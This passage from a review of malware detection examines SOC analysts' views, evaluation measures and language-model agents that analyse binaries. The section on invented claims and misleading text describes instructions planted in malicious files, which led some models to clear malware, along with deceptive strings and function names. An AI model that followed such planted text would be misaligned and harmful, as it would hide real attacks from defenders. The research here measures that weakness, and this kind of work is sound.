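Many researchers have tried to make learned detectors more acceptable by explaining their scores. A common kind of explanation lists the features that contributed most. SHAP, a widely used method, starts from the model's average score and divides the difference between that and the file's score among the features. Suppose, in a much simplified example, that a model uses only two features:

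| Information given to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.50 |
| The code section has high entropy | 0.70 |
| The file has no digital signature | 0.63 |
| Both | 0.93 |

High entropy raises the score by 0.20 if the model receives that feature first and by 0.30 if it receives it second. SHAP assigns it the average, 0.25. The missing signature adds 0.13 if it comes first and 0.23 if it comes second, so its share is 0.18. The two shares and the starting value of 0.50 add up to 0.93. Thousands of features have too many possible orders to try, so practical versions use shortcuts.

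This explanation lets a developer check whether the model relies on something sensible, but it doesn't show an analyst whether the program steals passwords. Mink and colleagues' participants made a similar distinction. Ten would use explanations to check a model, and nine would use them to understand a security event. The researchers described four kinds of explanation, based on important features, the model's confidence, similar past examples and the file's own history. For each kind, at least 14 of the 18 participants thought it would help. But participants also wanted information that these explanations lack, such as which addresses to block and what the attacker might be after.

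A manager and a researcher disagreed about confidence scores. The manager would have staff investigate anything below 70%, while the researcher said that a score of 72% makes security people nervous. Either reaction makes sense only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 72 of every 100 files scored 72% are malicious.

Some participants feared that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack. According to *ContextBuddy* (2025), showing analysts a recommendation with an explanation can speed up their decisions but also lead them to rely on it too much. Delaying the recommendation reduces that risk, but experienced analysts may then rely on it too little. The paper's system instead lists evidence for and against each type of attack, without recommending a conclusion.

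### Language models and missed attacks

Interviews so far provide little information about language models. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. All 25 had experience with language models.

Participants liked the models for drafting incident reports and summarising news about threats. One SOC was testing automatic report writing when interviewed and later put it into regular use. Most participants rejected the models for detecting attacks and analysing incidents, often because a general-purpose model has no information about the organisation. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night resemble data theft.

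A few participants considered using language models on malware, for instance to summarise what a program did in a sandbox. They thought the models could not deobfuscate malicious code. Some of them said this as early as 2025, and the next section covers how well newer agents reverse-engineer programs.

Participants in Thurner and colleagues' study rated over-reliance highest of five risks. They feared that analysts would gradually stop checking a model's answers and miss a real attack. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," said one security chief. Most participants wanted language models to err on the side of false alarms, nearly the opposite of what Mink and colleagues heard about detectors.

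The difference probably comes from the tool's job. A detector's false alarm gives an analyst one more alert to read, whereas an assistant that sorts alerts can mistakenly hide a real attack. But an assistant that kept every doubtful alert would save analysts little work.

Despite these doubts, many participants were willing to adopt language models, partly because they felt competition left them no choice. Thurner and colleagues contrast this with earlier machine-learning tools, which few SOCs used, citing Alahmadi and colleagues and a study by Vermeer and others of 17 practitioners who work with detection rules. The earlier studies attributed the low use to unreliable alarms and to models that nobody could test well enough for high-security environments.

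### What interviews can establish

Interviews are good for uncovering reasons that researchers had not considered, such as benign triggers, but the samples are too small and too far from random to show how common a reason is among SOCs. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited all their SOCs through existing contacts, and most of their participants worked in the United Kingdom. Mink and colleagues excluded mainland China and the European Economic Area because of privacy laws. Thurner and colleagues turned away three volunteers who had never used a language model, so their participants were probably more interested in the technology than most.

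What people say can also differ from what they do. Almost all of Thurner and colleagues' participants thought companies could easily prevent data leaks by running language models on their own machines, yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud models in their SOCs. Records of actual use can help check what people say in interviews. Thurner and colleagues cite a study by Singh and others of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked language models over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help interpreting data and rarely asked for high-stakes decisions, which fits the interviews.

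None of the interview studies compared security operations centers (SOCs) that adopted a particular model with SOCs that rejected it. A participant may believe that false alarms led to a rejection when the real reason was the budget or an existing contract. To find out whether false alarms cause rejection, researchers could offer similar SOCs the same tool at different false-positive rates and see which ones keep using it.

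### Tests with people

In 2013, attackers stole customers' data from the retailer Target, whose new malware detector had cost $1.6 million. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, the detector raised an alarm and one of Target's SOCs passed it on to another, which took no action. A benchmark would count that alarm as a correct detection.

Most research papers report only measures like accuracy and AUC, which don't cover what happens after an alarm. Even researchers who want to help analysts seldom test whether they do. In *SoK*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on explainable machine learning in security, and 58% of the studies they selected aimed to help a model's users make decisions. Researchers had tested the explanations on users in only 14% of cases. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) likewise reports a lack of experiments on how the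 way a model's confidence is presented affects analysts' decisions.

In a US Navy project, Oesch, Bridges and colleagues watched six Navy security operations center (SOC) analysts use two machine-learning tools on a large test network (*An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, 2020). The analysts didn't clearly understand how the tools produced their scores, so they distrusted or misused them. Neither education nor years of experience correlated with performance, but a study of six people could easily miss such a link.

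*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC without introducing a new tool. The analysts reviewed six cases based on real alarms from that SOC, decided whether each alarm was true or false, and explained why in their own words. Their decisions were right in 83% of the answers, but only 39% of the explanations gave the real cause.

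At least four of the six cases had a harmless cause, such as a scheduled security scan, so an analyst who called every alarm false would have been right at least 67% of the time. That makes the 83% less impressive than it looks. The low figure for explanations is more informative, because an analyst who makes the right decision for the wrong reason may get a similar case wrong later, and a test that records only decisions would not reveal this. The analysts' confidence did not indicate how good their explanations were.

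Such tests are rare. Moosmann and colleagues searched 257 documents and found 55 peer-reviewed papers with user studies. Most of these studies were based on interviews, and only seven on field exercises. In one of the larger exercises, 30 professional analysts sorted alarms, but the data came from a simulation run years earlier.

The longest trial took place in a university's security operations center. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how two researchers worked there as analysts for 14 months and built an assistant based on a language model. For each alert, the assistant checks outside addresses against reputation services, searches the logs for the computer involved, identifies its owner and drafts a report. Other analysts could use it during the last four months. They reused its output in more than 90% of cases, and the heaviest users saved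 an estimated 30% to 50% of their time. More analysts relied on the assistant after the researchers made its evidence easier to check.

This is good evidence that analysts will use an assistant that fits their work, but weaker evidence that the assistant improves that work. The time saved is relative to the analysts' own estimates of how long they take by hand. Reuse doesn't prove that the output was correct, because copying a wrong conclusion into the final report would also count as reuse.

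### Measures that a SOC could use

A more useful test would start from the number of alerts that a team can read in a day, *K*. The relevant precision is then

precision at *K* = malicious files among the *K* highest-scoring files / *K*

The team never reads the lower-ranked files, so their order doesn't matter that day.

Another measure is analysts' time. Half of the analysts in Kokulu and colleagues' study, but only a tenth of the managers, complained about how their SOC measured performance. Some of the usual measures, such as the number of alerts closed, reward quick decisions whether or not they are right. A better measure is

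time per correct decision = total time spent / number of correct decisions

To find out how much harm a tool's mistakes do, researchers can take the files that the tool gets wrong and have one group of analysts judge them with the tool's verdict and a similar group without it:

harm from wrong verdicts = error rate with the verdict − error rate without it

Testing whether an explanation helps requires a separate comparison between analysts who see only the verdict and analysts who also see the explanation. A good explanation makes analysts more likely to accept a correct verdict and less likely to accept a wrong one. If they become more likely to accept both, the explanation has only made the tool more persuasive.

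### An example with 50 alerts

Suppose that a company's computers meet 10,000 new files in a day, 40 of them malicious, and that its analysts can examine 50. The company is choosing between two models. (All numbers in this example are invented.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files among the 50 highest scores | 20 | 30 |
| Benign files ranked above each remaining malicious file, on average | 200 | 5,000 |
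| Precision at 50 | 40% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.99 | 0.87 |

Model A has a much better AUC because it ranks all the malware fairly high. Model B ranks a quarter of the malware no better than chance, but it gives these analysts ten more malicious files to examine. If they could read several hundred alerts a day, Model A would be the better choice.

The company picks Model B and runs a trial with the 50 files the model ranks highest. The model's verdict is "malicious" for all 50 and wrong for 20. Three similar groups of analysts judge the same files. One group sees no verdict, another sees the verdict, and the third sees the verdict and an explanation.

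| | No verdict | Verdict | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files recognised, out of 30 | 24 | 28 | 28 |
| Benign files cleared, out of 20 | 16 | 11 | 17 |
| Correct decisions, out of 50 | 40 | 39 | 45 |
| Total time in minutes | 500 | 350 | 405 |
| Minutes per correct decision | 12.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

The verdict helps analysts recognise four more malicious files but leads them to condemn five more benign ones, so the total number of correct decisions barely changes. On the files that the model gets wrong, the verdict raises their error rate from 20% to 45%. It also saves them two and a half hours. Whether the company should show the verdict depends on how the harm from missing malware compares with the harm from removing a harmless program.

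The explanation is clearly worth the 55 minutes it takes to read here, because it prevents six of the nine mistakes on benign files without causing any new ones on malware. The analysts still recognise only 28 of the day's 40 malicious files, mainly because ten never reached them.

This trial tests only the effect of false alarms. To test the danger that worried Thurner and colleagues' participants most, researchers would also have to include malicious files that the model classifies as harmless.

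### A triage system that awaits its test

Alharbi and Syed published a plan in November 2026 that includes some of these measures. Their proposed system ranks each week's suspicious Windows programs for forensic investigators, who can examine only a few in depth. It calibrates the scores, explains each one and warns when new files differ too much from the training data. They plan to report precision at *K* and workload, which they define as the share of the weekly queue an investigator must review to find 90% of the malware.

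Workload is a sensible measure, but it means little on Alharbi and Syed's main test set. EMBER2024 supplies 45,000 Windows programs a week, half of them malicious, so investigators would have to review 20,250 files a week even with a perfect ranking. Alharbi and Syed also plan a version with about one malicious file for every 55 benign ones. If they keep all the benign files, investigators with a perfect ranking would review only about 370 files a week.

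They also want to check whether explanations make sense in terms of behaviour. The system translates the most important features into techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue, where that is possible, and compares them with the techniques that *capa* found in the file. The consistency score is

2 × techniques on both lists / (techniques on the first list + techniques on the second)

If the explanation points to three techniques and *capa* found two of those and no others, the score is 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8. Alharbi and Syed acknowledge that a high score makes an explanation plausible but doesn't prove the verdict correct. They will test whether the score is higher for correct verdicts than for wrong ones. If it is, the score would be useful as a warning. Many files may get no score at all, because so few of EMBER's features describe behaviour.

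The plan has no results yet, and it may never involve an investigator, because Alharbi and Syed will ask experts to rate the system only if they obtain ethics approval. Ratings would be of limited use anyway. Mink and colleagues' participants approved of nearly every kind of explanation they were offered, and that approval is weak evidence that their decisions would improve.

### Why such trials are rare

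Security staff are hard to recruit for studies. Kokulu and colleagues invited 57 people to get 18 interviews, and Mink and colleagues needed almost a year to find 18 participants. Alahmadi and colleagues point out that some SOCs judge analysts by the number of alerts they close. An hour spent taking part in a study can therefore count against them.

A trial also needs about 200 decisions in each of two groups to detect an improvement from 80% to 90% correct by the usual statistical standards, and more if analysts differ a lot in skill. At ten minutes each, 400 decisions would take about 67 hours of analysts' time. Moosmann and colleagues' exercise, with 12 analysts and six cases, could produce only 72 decisions.

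Experiments on live alerts are also risky, since a wrong verdict could lead an analyst to ignore a real attack. Banstola and colleagues wanted to disrupt the SOC as little as possible and ruled out controlled experiments. Replaying old alerts avoids that risk, but researchers then need confidential data from a SOC and reliable knowledge of what caused each alert.

By comparison, a researcher can train a model on EMBER and calculate its AUC within a day or so, without anyone's permission. Vendors could run trials with their own customers, and may well do so privately, but they have little reason to publish unfavorable results.

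## Do language-model agents that take programs apart answer the analysts' question?

Malware analysts mainly want to know what a program does. Since 2025, several research groups have built agents to find this out by taking the program apart. An agent here is a language model that can call other software, read the results and choose its next step. Its most important tool is usually a decompiler, which translates machine code into something close to readable source code.

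Microsoft presented one such agent, Project Ire, in August 2025. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, ordinary analysis tools first identify the file's type, its structure and the parts worth examining, then reconstruct its control-flow graph. The language model summarises each important function, calling further tools as needed. The agent records every finding in a log, the "chain of evidence", so that a person can trace a conclusion back to a function. Finally, it writes a report and labels the file malicious or benign. It can also call a validator, which compares the report's claims with the log and draws on statements by Microsoft's reverse engineers.

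One of the test files was a tool for disabling antivirus software. Ire's report identifies a function that lists the processes of several security products, and another that terminates any process whose name contains given text. An analyst can look up both functions in the code. The agent also misidentified a third function as a defence against debugging, but the validator found no support for that claim, and the report marks it as unconfirmed.

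A classifier such as EMBER's model applies the same calculation to the same 2,351 measurements of every file and returns a score in a fraction of a second. An agent chooses what to read, and it can use anything in the code, including how one function depends on another. But it is much slower, each file costs money to analyze, and two runs on the same file can produce different reports.

### Project Ire on easy and hard files

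Microsoft published two tests of Ire. The first used public collections of Windows drivers, programs that operate hardware and have extensive rights on the computer. Ire labelled 90% of them correctly, with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83, and wrongly flagged 2% of the benign drivers. The malicious drivers came from a public database of drivers that attackers use, and the benign ones came from Windows Update. Taking the two groups from different sources is the same sampling problem that made several benchmarks too easy. The language model's training data may also have included information about some of the drivers.

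The second test is more informative. Ire received nearly 4,000 files that no automated tool at Microsoft could classify and that were waiting for an expert. All of them were newer than the language models' training data. Precision was 0.89, recall 0.26 and the false-positive rate 4%. Microsoft does not give the number of malicious files, but the three figures fit together only if slightly more than half of the files were malicious. That gives roughly these counts:

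| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 580 | 1,640 | 2,220 |
| Benign files | 70 | 1,710 | 1,780 |

The 650 flagged files are a good place for analysts to start, because nearly nine in ten are malicious. The other label is almost no use to them, because about half of the files that Ire did not flag were also malicious, only slightly below the 55% share in the whole collection.

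If there were 55 benign files for every malicious one, the same error rates would give a precision of only about 11%, so Ire needs other tools to filter out most of the benign files first.

### Is Ire in use?

In 2025 Microsoft said that Ire's report on one advanced attacker's malware was strong enough to justify automatic blocking, and that Defender had since blocked the file. It planned to use the prototype inside the Defender organisation under the name Binary Analyzer. *Project Ire*, a web page that Microsoft rewrote after early June 2026, still describes this as a plan, stating that the agent "will ship as Binary Analyzer", and repeats the driver figures without adding new ones. Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced that Ire runs routinely in Defender, so the public evidence is of a prototype that has contributed to a few decisions.

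The newest published example is a file that only one of 72 VirusTotal engines flagged on 28 May 2026. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* (2026) describes how Ire examined the file in one run, without any information about its origin, and labelled it malicious. The report covers how the program installs itself, which registry entry restarts it at login, and how it formats messages to the attacker's server. These details match the security company Acronis's analysis of a known backdoor, LOTUSLITE, but the file names, folders and registry values all differ, so a list of known file names would have missed the new variant.

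Analysts ask for this kind of description. But Microsoft's staff had searched VirusTotal for files that behaved like LOTUSLITE, so they already expected this one to be malicious, and one chosen success can't show how often Ire succeeds. Despite the title, Ire didn't name the malware family. People linked the file to LOTUSLITE when they compared the two reports.

### Finding attack techniques in machine code

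Other researchers have measured how accurate such descriptions are. *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent* (Xuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTPDetect, which names the techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue that a file's code carries out but gives no verdict on the file.

The catalogue has about 200 techniques, so a program with 4,000 functions has about 800,000 function-technique pairs to check. TTPDetect first uses a text search to find functions that resemble a technique's description. A language model then discards unlikely pairs, leaving 86% fewer than the text search alone. For each remaining pair, the agent reads as many neighbouring functions as it needs and applies a written checklist for that technique.

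The checklists are meant to counter language models' tendency to name too many techniques. Xuan and colleagues showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model they used throughout, a function that removes the hooks through which security software monitors a program. The model correctly identified the technique as impairing defences, but added four wrong ones. When they asked about one of these, deleting the traces of an attack, the model confirmed it, apparently because both techniques involve removing something.

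For the main test, the researchers compiled the leaked source code of 18 malware projects, removed the function names and labelled functions by hand. The table shows average results for 14 techniques on 181 functions.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question about each function | 72% | 68% |
| The same, with generated function names and summaries | 83% | 75% |
| TTPDetect without the neighbouring functions | 85% | 74% |
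| TTPDetect without the checklists | 78% | 87% |
| TTPDetect | 93% | 94% |

These scores may be too high, since Claude could have seen some of the leaked source code in training. But some of the errors are harmless. Precision was lowest, at 62.5%, for starting automatically at login, partly because TTPDetect counted programs that schedule a task to run at login. ATT&CK lists scheduled tasks separately, but an analyst would learn either way that the malware restarts.

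Xuan and colleagues also ran TTPDetect on eight real malicious programs without source code. It named 95 techniques, and human reviewers confirmed 83 of them, or 87%. Experts had published detailed reports on two of the programs. Seven of the techniques in those reports were visible in the files, and TTPDetect found six of them. It also found 21 correct techniques that weren't in the reports.

Eight programs are very few, and none was benign. Harmless software can use some of the same techniques as malware, so TTPDetect suits an analyst who already knows that a file is malicious.

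### Reports that a second agent reviews

*Malaika* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that writes full reports on Android apps. The system picks out functions that use sensitive permissions or contain suspicious text. An agent called the Explorer investigates each one and proposes an explanation, and a second agent, the Reviewer, sends the explanation back if the code doesn't support it. The system may name an ATT&CK technique only after looking it up in a copy of the catalogue.

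Malaika recognised 93% of 230 malicious apps and scored 96% on 25 benign ones, which presumably means one false alarm. With so few benign apps, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 20%. Analysts had written reports on the apps, and Malaika's descriptions of behaviour agreed with theirs better than those of two earlier systems did, with an F1 score of 0.69 compared with 0.62 and 0.57.

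For a closer look at 20 apps, Qian and colleagues compared Malaika with Claude Code and Codex, general coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The counts are averages of three runs.

| System and language model | Correct techniques | Wrong techniques | Precision | Recall | Cost per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaika, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75 | 37 | 68% | 25% | $0.33 |
| Malaika, GPT-5.4 | 64 | 57 | 42% | 23% | $1.67 |
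| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 159 | 110 | 59% | 51% | $1.54 |
| Claude Code with added malware instructions, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41 | 209 | 16% | 13% | $0.42 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 56 | 41 | 56% | 19% | $0.96 |

Qian and colleagues conclude that the structure around the model matters more than people usually assume. DeepSeek's results support this conclusion, because the model was far more precise in Malaika than in Claude Code. GPT-5.4's results fit it less well, because that model was less precise in Malaika than in Codex.

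They also prefer Malaika, which reports fewer techniques, to Claude Code, but that preference is debatable. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 named 157 more techniques than Malaika, and 84 of them were correct. An analyst who must clean up an infected phone may well accept 73 extra wrong leads to get those 84, especially if each wrong lead takes only a minute to dismiss, though someone who feeds the results into a database without checking them would not.

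The reference answers make both systems look worse than they are. Nobody had listed the techniques in each app, so Qian and colleagues used the techniques documented for the app's whole malware family. One app may contain only some of these, which lowers recall, and it may contain others that nobody has documented, which lowers precision. TTPDetect made 21 correct additions to two expert reports, which suggests that undocumented techniques are common. Some of the errors are real, though, such as when Claude Code analyzed one spyware app and cited a technique number that doesn't exist and mistook simple text encoding for an encrypted connection.

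The Reviewer contributed surprisingly little. Removing it raised the number of correct techniques from 75 to 78 and wrong ones from 37 to 40, and cut the cost by almost half.

### Should a fixed rule decide the verdict?

A language model can give a verdict on a file directly, or it can list claims about the file and leave a fixed rule to turn them into a verdict. The second method lets an analyst see exactly how each claim counted. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) compared the two methods on 597 Windows and 598 Linux programs, using six language models. Both methods received the same evidence about each file, such as its imports and readable text. The main test did not include decompiled code, so it covers the last step of an agent's work, reaching a verdict, more than taking the program apart.

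In the second method, the model gives each claim a category and a severity from 1 to 5. The rule then calculates

score = the sum over all claims of (category weight × severity multiplier)

An invented example has three claims about a program. The first, that the program may make itself restart, has weight 2.0 and severity 4 (multiplier 1.25), so it adds 2.5. The second, that it contains a web address, has weight 1.0 and severity 3 (multiplier 1.0), so it adds 1.0. The third, that it has a trusted signature, has weight −1.5 and also severity 3, so it subtracts 1.5. The total is 2.0. Choi set a separate threshold for each model, using other files. The program is suspicious under the threshold for Qwen3.5 (1.75) but benign under the one for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2.575).

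| Model | Accuracy, direct verdict | Accuracy, fixed rule | False alarms on Windows programs, direct | False alarms on Windows programs, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96% | 88% | 0.3% | 22% |
| GLM-5.2 | 96% | 84% | 1.0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 72% | 19% | 13% |
| Gemma4-31B | 90% | 84% | 1.7% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89% | 85% | 2.4% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% | 71% | 10% | 35% |

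The direct verdict was more accurate for all six models. Choosing the thresholds with knowledge of the right answers did not eliminate the difference. However, Choi set the category weights by hand, and weights learned from labelled files might do better. Trident's developers, by contrast, tested their rules against benign programs.

A fixed rule does let a company change the weights and recalculate old verdicts without paying for the model again or even having access to it. A provider withdrew two other models during the study, but Choi could still recalculate their verdicts from the stored claims. However, a second set of rules, the one MARS uses by default, gave the same label in only half of all cases, so the labels depend heavily on who writes the rules.

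The accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well the agents would work in real use. Choi trained a small conventional classifier on five facts about each file: processor type, size, entropy, packing and signature. On Windows programs, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on malicious and on benign files) was 93.6%, while the language models' direct verdicts averaged 92.4%. Processor type alone gave 86.9%, because most of the 32-bit programs were malicious and most of the 64-bit ones benign. The comparison favours the small classifier, which was trained on files from the same collection. On the 300 files where it was least certain, it was right 71% of the time and the language models 84% to 94%, so the models were using more than these shortcuts. The best false-positive rate, 0.3%, is one error on 297 programs, which is too small a sample to establish a rate below 0.1%.

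### The newest models on unpublished programs

A language model may do well on known malware because its training data included descriptions of it. To avoid this, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, had experts write 19 new programs, which took more than 5,000 hours. Their benchmark, SRE-Bench, published in August 2026, has 262 versions of these programs, many protected against analysis. The research team includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

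Four of the 19 programs imitate malware without doing real harm. For these, the agent has to undo the program's effects on an infected test machine without damaging the user's files. This resembles the work of a team that cleans up after an attack, and a grading program can check the result.

Each version comes with six tasks. Under public conditions, GPT-5.6-Sol solved all six for 31.5% of the versions and Claude Fable 5.1 for 26.9%. GPT-6-Astra ran inside OpenAI with no spending limit and no safeguards against misuse. At least one of its four attempts succeeded for 99.2% of the versions. These figures cover all five kinds of program in the benchmark, from games to device software, so the rates for malware alone may differ.

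Security staff who told Thurner and colleagues that language models could not cope with disguised malicious code were wrong about the strongest model. The protections cut GPT-5.6-Sol's average from 4.69 tasks to 2.50, but GPT-6-Astra largely kept its score, at about one and a half times the cost per point. A company may not be able to reproduce those conditions, because public models have safeguards and its budget is limited. Its analysts have no grading program to check the answers, so they would also have to work out which of four attempts was right, which Spence and colleagues say remains difficult.

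### Invented claims and misleading text

A false statement in a report can do more damage than a wrong score. If an agent invents a web address, the team may search its logs for that address, find nothing and conclude that no other computer is infected. *LCC-LLM* (Pedraza Pohlenz, Hadi and colleagues, 2026) treats such unsupported details as a main weakness of language models in this work. In the system it describes, the model checks its draft against evidence from the file. All ten reports in a small trial on real malware passed the paper's test, but the test seems to measure whether a report has the required parts more than whether its statements are true.

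Malware authors can also put text into a program to influence the model. The LOTUSLITE variant contains the string "BelievemeIamMustang-Panda", which includes the name of a known group of attackers. This could be a joke, a leftover or a false trail, and Ire's report draws no conclusion about who wrote the program. The program also has a function whose name suggests it handles a network driver, though it only writes a registry entry. Ire's report flags the name as suspicious but doesn't claim that the program intercepts traffic. In SRE-Bench, removing function names made the tasks considerably harder for the models, which is a reason to expect misleading names to cause trouble too.

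Choi added instructions to the evidence about malicious files to test the effect of planted text. Average recall hardly changed, but the results differed greatly between models. With the fixed rule, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 28 of 44 malicious files that it had previously flagged, while GLM-5.2 missed none of 64. Removing suspicious details such as web addresses from the evidence did more harm overall, lowering recall by 10 percentage points for direct verdicts and by 29 for the fixed rule. These tests changed only the evidence the models received. An attacker who could try many versions of a real program might do better.

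Even without an attacker, results vary from run to run. When Choi repeated the direct verdict ten times on each of 30 Windows programs, three models gave the same verdict (alarm or no alarm) every time on 70% to 90% of the programs. Two Malaika runs on the same app typically shared about 61% of the techniques named in either run. For two runs of Codex with GPT-5.4, the figure was about 20%.

Practising analysts had little part in evaluating these systems. A language model graded the quality of Malaika's reports. People checked whether TTPDetect named the correct techniques, but not whether the list helped anyone. Choi did not measure any effect on analysts' work. In Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, Microsoft's research manager Mike Walker mentions several cases in which Ire disagreed with a human expert and was right. That is encouraging, but how much it matters depends on how often the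 expert was right when they disagreed.

### A second stage behind cheap classifiers

Cost is the simplest argument for giving agents only the files that other tools leave undecided. Choi estimates that a direct verdict costs $3 to $6 per thousand files, with a median time of 2 to 29 seconds per file, depending on the model. Examining the code costs far more, from $0.33 per app with Malaika to $1.54 with Claude Code. The organisation in Oak Ridge's cost model, which has 125,000 files a year, would pay between $41,000 and $193,000 a year at those prices. If cheaper tools settled 99% of the files, using agents on the rest would cost under $2,000. An antivirus company's costs would be much higher. Spence and colleagues cite an estimate of 732,000 new malicious files a day, which would cost about $240,000 a day to examine at Malaika's price, not counting benign files.

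Agents also suit this position because experts now examine the undecided files by hand. An analyst who examines 20 files a week would need almost four years to finish Ire's 4,000. A few minutes' delay does no harm here, and a report with references to the code gives the analyst somewhere to start.

However, the files that reach the second stage are the hardest, and Ire found only a quarter of the malware among them. Stronger models would probably find more, but Microsoft has published no newer figures for such files. An agent at the second stage also can't catch malware that a classifier has already scored as clearly benign. And a wrong report takes longer to check than a wrong score, because the report is longer and sounds more convincing.

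Ire's usefulness depends largely on what the company does with a benign verdict. If the file stays in the queue for an expert, Ire's low recall does little damage, and the analysts still benefit from examining the 650 flagged files first. If the company closes the case on a benign verdict, it releases about 1,640 malicious files that an expert would otherwise have examined.
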